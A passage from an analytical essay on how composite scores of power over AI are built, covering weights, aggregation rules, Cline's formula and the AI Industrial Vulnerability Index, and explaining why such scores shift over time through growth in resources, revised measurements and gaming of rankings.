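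Changing the weights often can't solve the problem. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each component its stated importance in the five indices that used simple addition. Four of the five would need at least one negative weight. A university, for example, would lose points for doing better on a component, which no publisher could defend. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where the right weights ranged from 0.07 to 0.41.

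A dimension's weight can reasonably differ from its influence on the ranking, because influence measures what separates the actors in a table, which may differ from what makes them powerful. If every actor had the same amount of capital, capital would have no influence on their order at any weight, but each would still be much weaker without it. It is a mistake, however, to tell readers that a dimension accounts for a fifth of the result just because its weight is one fifth.

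Overlap is the likely problem in scores of power over AI, because capital, compute and talent tend to go together. A score that lists them separately may largely count the same success three times, while a small company that owns a vital machine gets points only under the chokepoint entry.

### Three actors and three winners

The figures below are invented. They rate a state, a chip supplier and an AI developer from 0 to 100 on six dimensions.

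| | State | Chip supplier | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Compute | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Authority | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Chokepoint control | 40 | 95 | 15 |
| Attention | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Talent | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| **Equal weights** | 51.7 | 48.3 | **53.3** |
| **Chokepoint weight doubled** | 50.0 | **55.0** | 47.9 |
| **Authority weight doubled** | **57.1** | 42.1 | 46.4 |

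With equal weights, the developer comes first and the supplier last. Doubling the weight of chokepoint control means counting that score twice and dividing the total by seven. The supplier then scores (290 + 95) ÷ 7 = 55.0 and moves to first place, while the developer falls to last. Doubling the weight of authority instead puts the state first.

Much smaller changes in the weights are enough to change which actor ranks first. Equal weights give each dimension 16.7 percent of the total. If the builder raised authority to just over 18.3 percent and divided the rest equally among the other dimensions, the state would overtake the developer. The supplier takes the lead once chokepoint control has about 21.6 percent. The developer's first place therefore means little, because no expert could show that authority deserves 16.7 percent of the weight rather than 18.5.

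Equal weights don't give the dimensions equal influence here either. Authority scores differ by up to 85 points and capital scores by only 30, so authority can separate two actors by 14.2 points in the final score and capital by 5.

If one actor scored higher than another on all six dimensions, it would rank higher under any choice of weights. But each of these three actors leads on at least one dimension, so a builder who wanted a particular one to win could find weights that put it first.

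### Choosing the weights

Builders often present equal weights as the neutral choice. They are simple and easy to explain, and they make it harder for a builder to favour a particular actor, but the resulting scores depend on how the builder divides the subject. If the three-actor table split chokepoint control into chips and the machines that make them, and each actor had the same score on both, seven equal weights would count chokepoint control twice and the supplier would win. Schwab and colleagues' six equal clusters have this problem too.

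Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. The best known is principal component analysis, which in its usual form finds the combination of indicators that varies most between actors. It gives high weights to indicators that move together. This suits a researcher who wants to summarise a table in one number, but it has little to do with power. Companies that control a chokepoint are often otherwise unremarkable, so the method could give that control a low weight because it doesn't rise and fall with money and talent. Paruolo and colleagues add that the resulting weights are hard to interpret and explain. One index of market regulation dropped the method for a simpler one.

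Expert weights at least rest on reasons that others can dispute. The Lowy Institute, for example, states the weights in its Asia Power Index and where they came from. Its *What is Power?* attributes them to the collective judgement of the institute's experts, who drew on academic literature and consulted policymakers in the region.

| Resources | Weight | Influence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic capability | 17.5% | Economic relationships | 15% |
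| Military capability | 17.5% | Defence networks | 10% |
| Resilience | 10% | Diplomatic influence | 10% |
| Future resources | 10% | Cultural influence | 10% |
| **Total** | **55%** | **Total** | **45%** |

The Lowy Institute calculates these eight measures from 131 indicators. It scores each country on each indicator by its distance from the best and worst performers, a form of min–max scaling, so the scores depend on which countries are in the group. The group has grown from 25 members in 2019 to 27. A new member that is weaker than the rest on some indicator lowers the bottom of that scale and raises the other countries' scores. The effect is probably small, because the weakest members were already close to zero on many indicators.

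The division into resources and influence is useful, because the index adds what a country has to what it appears to achieve. The Lowy Institute's *Asia Power Index 2019 Methodology* (2019) explains how its researchers also compare the two. They draw a straight line through the countries' resource and influence scores and use it to predict how much influence each country should have. The Power Gap is the country's actual overall score minus the score it would have with the predicted influence. Since resources are the same in both, this comes to

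Power Gap = weight of influence × (actual influence − predicted influence)

Raising the total weight of influence would therefore widen every gap but not turn an underachiever into an overachiever. This makes the comparison more robust than the overall ranking, although a country's geography or alliances may explain its gap just as well as its skill in using its resources.

The Lowy Institute reports that, in its own sensitivity analysis, the data affected the rankings more than the weights did. For large gaps this is surely right. No reasonable weights would put India, with 40.5 points, ahead of China. But Shen (2026), in *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*, reports that the United States leads China by only 5.3 points, 78.9 to 73.6, with an advantage in defence networks, while China is well ahead in economic relationships. Moving the whole 10 percent weight for defence networks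 to economic relationships would put China ahead overall if the American lead in defence networks and the Chinese lead in economic relationships added up to more than 53 points. A similar change would put Japan ahead of India if India's lead on the measure losing weight and Japan's lead on the measure gaining it added up to more than just 19 points.

The institute describes its weights as reflecting the relative importance of each measure for exercising power. But if the weights barely affect the result, the index may not give the measures the importance its experts intended, as happened with the Human Development Index.

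The Asia Power Index website has a calculator that lets users set the weights of the index's eight measures. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries' AI research, industry and infrastructure, also has adjustable weights. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) describes an edition of the tool with 42 indicators for 36 countries. Vanessa Parli, Stanford HAI's director of research, says the developers made the weights adjustable because people disagree about what defines a country's standing in AI.

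Letting users choose the weights acknowledges that disagreement and shows readers which results depend heavily on the weights. It also lets an interested party pick weights that favour its own side and publish the result under Stanford's name. Most readers will never change the settings, so the default weights still determine what newspapers report. A calculator that changes only the weights also leaves the normalisation unchanged. A user who thinks one extreme value has compressed everyone else's scores on an indicator can give that indicator more weight, but this raises the outlier's score as well.

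In the 2024 edition of Stanford's tool, the United States came first and led on nearly every pillar (group of indicators). It had $67.2 billion of private AI investment in 2023 against China's $7.8 billion, and 61 notable models against 15. A user could put China first by giving nearly all the weight to patents, where China led, but few sensible weightings would do so. The United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea came fifth, sixth and seventh. Small changes to the weights might reorder these three, so a reader would need to test their order before treating it as a finding.

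## Ways of combining the dimensions

After choosing scales and weights, the builder of an index still needs a rule for combining the scores (an aggregation rule). Most of the indices described so far add them up. This assumes that an actor can make up for a lack of one resource with enough of another, which is often false. A lab with 100,000 chips and no engineers can't train a model, and another 100,000 chips won't help. Choosing an aggregation rule therefore means making an assumption about how resources work together. Resources are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of another, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

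### Sums, products and minimums

Most indices use one of three rules:

- Sum: multiply each score by its weight and add the results. With equal weights, this is the ordinary average.
- Product: raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean.
- Minimum: take the lowest score.

All three are cases of one formula, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) set out in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*:

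score = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + …)^(1/p)

Here x₁ is the first normalised score, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The builder chooses p, which sets the elasticity of substitution between the dimensions at 1 ÷ (1 − p). When p is 1, the formula is a sum and the elasticity is infinite. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes a product, with an elasticity of 1. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum, with an elasticity of 0.

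The three rules give different results for the invented state, chip supplier and AI developer, with equal weights throughout.

| Rule | State | Chip supplier | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (average) | 51.7 | 48.3 | **53.3** |
| Product (geometric mean) | **45.3** | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| Minimum | **20** | 5 | 5 |

The developer leads on the sum because its 90s for attention and talent make up for its 5 for authority. The state leads on the geometric mean and the minimum because it has no score below 20. Under the geometric mean, raising the developer's authority from 5 to 6 would offset a fall in its talent from 90 to 75, since 6 × 75 equals 5 × 90. In a sum, the same increase would offset a fall of only one point. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so the developer's talent could fall from 90 to 5 without changing its overall score of 5.

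Multiplying the scores magnifies errors in the low ones. Authority is hard to measure, and another index builder might reasonably give the developer 21 for it instead of 5. That would raise the developer's average by less than 3 points but its geometric mean by almost 10, enough to overtake the state.

Zeros are worse still, because a single one reduces the whole product to zero, and min–max scaling gives a zero to whichever actor comes last on a dimension. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, avoids this by replacing every zero with one billionth. An organisation that came first on two of its three measures and last on the other would then score 0.001 out of 1. If the replacement value were one hundredth, it would score 0.215. The choice of this value largely determines the score of any organisation that comes last on a measure and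 hardly affects the rest.

The combining rule matters most for actors with uneven scores. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on ten invented countries, and switching from the average to the minimum moved no country by more than two places. But the geometric mean gave zero to two countries with opposite failings, one with the worst environmental scores and one with the worst social scores. In *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, Höhn (2011) recalculated CINC with a geometric mean, as Kadera and Sorokin had proposed, and China's score for the 1950s fell because its huge population no longer made up for its weaker components. Many actors in tables of power over AI have uneven scores, since companies have little authority and few governments have many chips.

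An index builder who is unsure which rule to use can publish scores under two. *The Token Efficiency Index* treats disagreement between the sum and the product as informative because it shows which organisations rely on strong results to offset a weak one. In the table above, the state's geometric mean is 88 percent of its average, while the developer's is only 67 percent.

### Complements or substitutes in AI

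*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI developers can substitute compute for staff, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the labs strongly increased their research compute per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.

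The second estimate measures compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is about zero, which makes compute and staff perfect complements and would justify taking the minimum of the two. The first estimate is closer to justifying adding them, so the rule the evidence supports depends largely on the unit used for compute.

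Neither estimate is strong, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption particularly weakens the second estimate, since it fixes the number of large experiments each lab could run.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt scores that add the dimensions together. The standard economic model of research adds up researchers, adjusted for their productivity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead treats research as a set of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61.

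Tadepalli asks whether AI could speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people. That requires improvement in both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks). The slower of the two determines the long-run rate of progress, even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well above zero. Progress accelerates only if the return on each exceeds 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and averaging them to 2.26 would hide how barely efficiency meets the condition. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, the return on capability exceeded 1 in 85 percent of simulations and the return on efficiency in 56 percent, but both did so in only 49 percent.

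The model also suggests that the best rule depends on how far ahead we are scoring. If one complementary resource keeps growing faster than another, the scarce one holds an actor back more each year. The case for using the minimum is therefore stronger for a forecast ten years ahead than for a score for this year.

These studies concern the production of AI, and power over other actors can work differently. A company that wants a government to drop a law may need only one effective threat, such as to stop supplying an essential input, move its investments abroad or turn public opinion against the government. The highest score then matters most, which puts the chip supplier first with 95, ahead of the state and the developer with 90 each. A product or a minimum is better for judging who can build the most capable models, because that takes chips, staff and money together. A builder who wants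 to judge who would prevail in a dispute should first ask whether one strong resource would be enough.

### Inputs an actor can buy or borrow

An actor may score low on a dimension only because it buys what it needs. The state in the table has 80 for capital and 20 for compute. Suppose it could turn 30 points of capital into 30 points of compute. Its average would not change, because a sum already assumes that actors can exchange resources at the rates set by the weights. Its geometric mean would rise from 45.3 to 48.8, and its minimum would rise from 20 to 30, its score for talent. In an index that uses a product or a minimum, actors will therefore lose points for shortages they could easily fix, unless the builder works out such purchases before combining the scores.

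An actor should score lower if its supplier could refuse to supply it. Whitfill and Wu used rental prices for all the labs' compute, even though labs also buy chips, because owning and renting should cost about the same in a competitive market. That is reasonable for studying costs, but a company that rents compute to a lab has power over it that a chip seller doesn't have once the lab has bought the chips.

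*Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) describes how AI labs and cloud companies depend on each other. Microsoft has invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic. Both companies also supply computing power to these labs and compete with them for customers. A lab that wanted to leave its provider would face long contracts and a great deal of re-engineering. The cloud companies need the labs too, because the labs' models attract customers to their cloud services.

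Someone building a score could count how much of an input the actor would still have if its largest supplier refused to provide it. Suppose a developer uses a million chips. It owns 100,000, rents 600,000 from one cloud company and rents 300,000 from others. If it could replace 200,000 of the 600,000 within a year, it would get credit for 600,000 chips: the 100,000 it owns, the 300,000 it rents from other companies and the 200,000 replacements. This reflects its dependence on one company without treating all its rented chips as worthless.

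An actor can't buy authority on a market, but it can sometimes borrow it, as when a company persuades its government to press another government on its behalf. States borrow military strength through alliances, and Höhn reports that the political scientist James Lee Ray criticised CINC for leaving alliances out. But an ally can refuse to help, so borrowed strength should count for less than a state's own.

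### Cline's formula

Some formulas combine sums and products. Höhn's survey covers 69 power formulas, and the best known internationally comes from Ray Cline, an American intelligence analyst who first published it in 1975:

perceived power = (critical mass + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + national will)

Critical mass is population plus territory. In the 1977 version, the terms in the first bracket could add up to 515 points. The second bracket adds strategic purpose and national will, which could each reach 1.0, so the highest possible score was 515 times 2, or 1,030. Within each bracket, a high value for one term can make up for a low value for another, but the two brackets are multiplied, so a low total in either reduces the effect of the other. A country with a perfect strategy and no national will would still have half of the maximum multiplier. Its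 total would be zero only if it lacked both strategic purpose and national will.

Multiplying by will makes some sense, given how much Hanoi's willingness to take losses mattered in the Vietnam War. But Cline had no data for strategic purpose or national will and set both by his own judgement. Raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.1 adds as much to a country's score as a 10 percent increase in its combined points for population, territory, economy and military.

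The published scores show the effect. In 1980 Cline gave the Soviet Union 458 points and the United States 304. According to Höhn, he marked the United States down because he blamed its defeat in Vietnam on misguided strategy and a lack of resolve. Taiwan scored 49 and India 36, and critics accused Cline of rewarding anticommunist allies. Iran fell from 128 in 1977 to 16 in 1980, though the highest possible score had hardly changed. Iran kept its people and territory through the 1979 revolution, so most of the fall probably came from the judged terms.

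Analysts still use the formula. *The Sino-American dispute for world hegemony* (Fayal and Freire, 2025) applies an updated version to the United States and China. Every country with more than 200 million people gets the full 50 points for population, so the two countries score the same on population even though China has about four times as many people. Fayal and Freire find a relative American advantage, largely because they judge that China's form of government makes it harder for the state to meet people's aspirations. Someone who thought China had the better long-term strategy could use the same figures to put China ahead. Anyone who uses the formula should at least publish the first bracket separately, so that readers can apply their own multiplier.

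### The AI Industrial Vulnerability Index

Pirrone and colleagues use a mathematical product to measure how exposed the AI industry is to a failure in its supplies. Their AI Industrial Vulnerability Index covers six leading developers as a group, with data up to November 2025, and they revised the paper in March 2026. A high score means that others, such as TSMC or grid operators, may have power over the industry, but the index doesn't measure any actor's power. However, it combines much the same inputs as a power score, and readers can check each step using its published figures.

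The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One faulty part can ruin a product however good the rest is. Pirrone and colleagues argue that AI developers likewise can't make up for missing electricity with more chips. The researchers rate each of five inputs from 0 (secure) to 1 (completely vulnerable), using a weighted average of two to four indicators.

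| Input | What the indicators measure | Vulnerability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Concentration among chip makers and designers, Taiwan's share of advanced capacity | 0.854 | 0.40 |
| Energy | Growth of AI's energy use and emissions relative to the world's, slowing gains in efficiency | 0.900 | 0.30 |
| Capital | Dependence on cloud investors, heavy spending, high valuations, share of venture capital | 0.525 | 0.15 |
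| Talent | Concentration of researchers, publications and patents | 0.537 | 0.10 |
| Data | Unreliability of models, training costs | 0.293 | 0.05 |

To set the weights in the last column, they asked how much production would suffer if each input fell by half. They then subtract each vulnerability from 1 to get the input's strength, and multiply the strengths:

index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^w₁ × (1 − V₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^w₅

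With the figures in the table, this gives

1 − 0.146^0.40 × 0.100^0.30 × 0.475^0.15 × 0.463^0.10 × 0.707^0.05 ≈ 0.811

Pirrone and colleagues publish 0.823 instead. Their score with equal weights for the five inputs and for the indicators within each input doesn't match their formula either. The table compares their published scores with the recalculated ones and with a weighted sum of the same vulnerabilities.

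| Version | Published | Recalculated | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.759 |
| Equal weights | 0.549 | 0.590 | 0.536 |
| Chosen weights, without two low-confidence indicators | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.797 |

The differences between the first two columns are too large to come from rounding. The five vulnerabilities follow correctly from the published indicators, so the differences probably arise in the final step. They don't change the general picture, but the effect of switching to equal weights shrinks from 0.27 to 0.22. About half of that effect comes from the weights inside each input. Making only those weights equal lowers the recalculated score to about 0.70, and so does making only the five main weights equal.

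The product also penalises a shortage of one input less than the O-ring argument implies. If the strength of energy halved from 0.10 to 0.05, an increase in the strength of compute from 0.146 to about 0.25 would cancel the effect. Yet Pirrone and colleagues say that abundant chips without power would produce almost nothing. They also describe a threshold below which a shortage of any one input makes production collapse, but in their formula this happens only when an input's strength is exactly zero. Using the minimum instead would fit their argument better, and would set the index at 0.900, the vulnerability of energy, whatever the weights.

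A more serious problem is that the score of 1.000, taken literally, means the six developers can't produce models at all, though they were releasing new ones at the time. Pirrone and colleagues had little confidence in two of their indicators, the concentration of elite researchers and the slowdown in energy efficiency. The efficiency indicator stood at zero because new chips were much more efficient. Without it, the vulnerability of energy rises from 0.900 to 1, so energy's strength falls to zero, and so does the whole product. Pirrone and colleagues nonetheless say this strengthens their findings.

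The cause is a cap on the two remaining energy indicators. AI's energy use was growing by 15 percent a year and world energy production by 4 percent, a ratio of 3.75, which the index cuts to its maximum of 1. Any industry whose energy use grew faster than world energy production would also score 1, even if it used hardly any electricity. Fast growth is a reason to worry about future shortages, but it doesn't show that the supply has already failed.

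To estimate the uncertainty in the index, Pirrone and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations that varied the indicators by up to 20 percent in either direction but kept the weights fixed. With their chosen weights, 95 percent of the results fell between 0.763 and 0.868, and they concluded that the score was stable. The equal-weight score, whether 0.549 or 0.590, is far below that range, so a range that allowed for disagreement about the weights would have to be much wider.

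The simulations also left the efficiency indicator unchanged, because its value is zero and 20 percent of zero is still zero. Pirrone and colleagues gave that indicator their lowest confidence rating, and it is the only one keeping the score below 1.000.

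## Why power scores change over time

An actor's power score can change from one year to the next for four reasons. The actor may have gained or lost resources, or the same resources may have become more or less useful. The score's builder may have changed the data or the method, or the actor may have set out to raise its score. Readers tend to assume that the resources changed, so the builder should test for all four causes before announcing that power has shifted.

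| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Resources changed | Compare raw quantities, such as chips or dollars, counted the same way on both dates |
| A resource became more or less useful | Check whether the same amount of it now achieves more or less |
| The measurement changed | Recalculate the old score with the new data and method |
| The actor responded to the score | Check whether closely related things that the score leaves out changed too |

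### Resources that grow at different rates

Modest differences in growth rates produce large gaps within a few years. Suppose two companies, Farrow and Garnet, start with the same amount of compute. Farrow doubles its compute every 6 months and Garnet every 9.

| Months | Farrow's compute | Garnet's compute | Farrow's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 2.5 | 61% |
| 24 | 16 | 6.3 | 72% |
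| 36 | 64 | 16 | 80% |

After two years Garnet has more than six times as much compute as it started with, but its share has fallen from 50 to 28 percent because total compute has grown even faster. An index that uses shares, as CINC does, would show Garnet declining, while one with fixed anchors would show it rising.

Real growth rates are close to these. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. At these rates, Anthropic's spending doubles every 6 months and OpenAI's about every 7.6 months. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures growth across the industry by the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter.

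At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68 percent as much compute in use as OpenAI. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending has, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around April 2027 and have about 55 percent of their combined compute by the end of that year.

This projection is rough because spending and compute don't grow at the same rate. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its H100 equivalents quadrupled each year, since newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI also expects chip production and capital spending to limit how long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing faster than the industry.

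### When a resource becomes more or less useful

In 1914 a country's steel output was a good guide to how many battleships, guns and railways it could build. Modern forces depend much more on electronics, software and precision manufacturing. China now makes more than half of the world's steel and the United States about 4 percent, but that does not mean China could build twelve times as many fighter jets.

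When a score uses fixed weights, a change in the military value of one component makes the score less accurate but doesn't change it. CINC, for example, has given steel a weight of one sixth for every year since 1816, even though steel's military value has fallen. Steel alone adds about 0.09 to China's CINC score and less than 0.01 to the American score.

AI systems that do research could change the value of talent in the same way, by letting compute replace some researchers. Two invented labs, Hollis and Ives, show how this could reverse a ranking.

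| | Hollis | Ives |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1,000 | 500 |
| H100 equivalents running AI researchers | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Researchers' work done by AI, if 200 H100 equivalents do the work of one person | 500 | 1,500 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **2,000** |

If AI can't do research, Hollis's workforce is twice as large as Ives's. The two are equal once 400 H100 equivalents can do one researcher's work, and Ives's is a third larger once 200 can. This change can happen without either lab hiring anyone or buying a chip.

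METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two studies in November 2026 that are relevant to changes in power scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

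AI models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If this pattern lasts, AI could make a lab's average programmer less important to its position and the few people who choose good research directions more important, but the lab's headcount can't show either change.

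In the other study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The published version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed, and METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

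Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that research labour has grown faster at Anthropic while compute has not. A twofold speed-up therefore counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already cancels out any gain in labour, though it doesn't rule out such a shortage later. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well compute can replace staff stop in 2024, before most of this change, so score weights based on them may be outdated.

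Neither METR study measures power. If every leading developer sped up equally, their ranking wouldn't change. The studies also don't show that a government, customer or rival now does anything it would not otherwise have done. Even the gain in research labour may be smaller than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the tasks in the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

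### When the measurement changes

The official estimate of Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent in 2014 because statisticians changed the base year from 1990 to 2010 and began to count industries, such as mobile phones and film, that the old figures largely missed. The revised figures put Nigeria ahead of South Africa as the largest economy in Africa. Kitchen observes that the revision would have almost doubled Nigeria's score under many formulas for national power.

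Nigeria's statisticians revised their economic figures back to 2010, and the new series showed ordinary growth between any two years. The new figures were an improvement, because the economy had been larger than anyone had recorded. An index builder who adopted them should have raised Nigeria's earlier scores as well, instead of showing a false leap in 2014.

Changes in coverage can also move a score when power hasn't changed. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership include Google's own chips only from 2023, so in a series that began in 2022, the share held by the five largest cloud companies would jump when those chips were added. Epoch AI therefore begins the series in 2024, so its rise from 63 to 71 percent doesn't come from adding Google's chips. Late data can create a false slowdown, as in Stanford HAI's incomplete figures for the last quarter of 2025. Accounting rules matter too, and a change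 in one moved OpenAI's annualised revenue by $20 billion.

METR's time horizons show how much a careful measure can change. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a statistical mistake. The correction was small compared with the uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. The range is wide partly because the test contained few very long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, the upper limit for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

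Growth rates can be more reliable than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount cancels out of a growth rate. An error that grew with the difficulty of the task would not cancel, and this could happen if, for example, METR recruited better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

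Even a correct growth rate depends on the scale used to measure progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they are for 26 AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A score that gave equal credit for every doubling would overstate the earlier progress relative to the later progress.

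### When actors respond to the score

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank published Doing Business, an annual report that came to rank 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report because of data irregularities. An internal review found problems in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes raised China's rank from 85th to 78th. The Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes rejected the findings about her role, and the Bank discontinued the report.

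The ranking had attracted this pressure because governments cared about it. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that the ranking led governments to change their business regulations. India's government aimed to reach the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms were real improvements. But the World Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could gain many places without helping companies anywhere else. Comparing those two cities with others, such as Bengaluru, would show how far the reforms reached.

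*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) found that some American law schools moved students with low test scores into part-time courses that the schools' ranking didn't count. The ranking was also partly self-fulfilling, because good applicants preferred highly ranked schools and so raised those schools' scores the next year. A power score could also be self-fulfilling if investors or allies favoured whichever actor it ranked first.

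Measuring progress by numbers can have much worse effects in war. Kitchen recalls that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, used counts of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam, with perverse effects on the military's behaviour. He also warns that improving a country's numbers on a dashboard can become the aim of policy. Military spending, for instance, rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption in procurement, none of which makes an army stronger.

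AI scores would be easy to influence in similar ways. A government could pass an AI law it doesn't intend to enforce. A chip maker could raise a chip's peak speed, which determines its H100 equivalents, without adding the memory needed to use that speed. To detect this, a score's builder could keep a few indicators unpublished and check whether they move with the published ones.

### How an advantage can feed itself

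A lead in one resource can help an actor gain the others. A company with capital buys compute, and researchers join because they need compute for their experiments. The better models they build attract users, whose payments and attention help the company raise more capital.

Whether this loop runs away depends on how much each round brings back. Suppose an AI company raises an extra $10 billion. If each round returns half of what went into the last, the company gains another 5, then 2.5, and so on, and the total approaches $20 billion:

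total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − *g*), if *g* is below 1

Here *g* is the return per round, which is 0.5 in this case. If *g* were 1.2, the company would gain another 12, then 14.4, then about 17.3, and its lead would grow until something outside the loop stopped it. AI research could add a shorter loop, in which better models do more research and so produce even better models, without first attracting users or investors. Davidson thinks the recent evidence favours such a loop accelerating, but that it could still go either way.

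The growing share of compute held by the five largest cloud companies fits the idea that a lead reinforces itself, but the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic does not. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic had only $9 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion, against just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Different accounting rules explain part of Anthropic's lead, but OpenAI still lost its large revenue advantage within months, even though it had more users and probably more compute.

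Several things can interrupt the loop:

- Investors can lose patience. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.
- Compute can run short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the supply. A company that can't serve new users gets no revenue from them.
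- Competitors can catch up by imitation. According to Epoch AI, the best models with freely downloadable weights were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress speeds up to twice its old rate, though, a lag of four months is as large a gap in capability as eight months used to be.
- A company can sell its advantage, as SpaceX does by renting data centre capacity not only to Anthropic but also to Google.

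Suppliers and regulators can also break the loop, as can chokepoints that lose leverage once they have been used. Anyone building a score who extrapolates a leader's growth should therefore state which of these limits the forecast leaves out.

### Fixed or changing weights

An index that covers many years can keep its weights fixed or change them as resources become more or less useful. Suppose a state's share of the world's steel falls from 40 to 30 percent while its share of compute rises from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose also that the early weights are 70 percent for steel and 30 percent for compute, and the late weights are the reverse.

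| Weights used | Early score | Late score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early weights in both years | 0.310 | 0.285 | −0.025 |
| Late weights in both years | 0.190 | 0.265 | +0.075 |
| Each year's own weights | 0.310 | 0.265 | −0.045 |

With fixed weights, the score changes only when the state's resources change, but whether it rises or falls depends on which year's weights are used. With each year's own weights, the score falls by 0.045. The change in resources, valued at the early weights, accounts for 0.025 of this, and the shift in weight from steel to compute accounts for the other 0.020. If steel really has lost that much of its value, the whole fall is a real loss of power.

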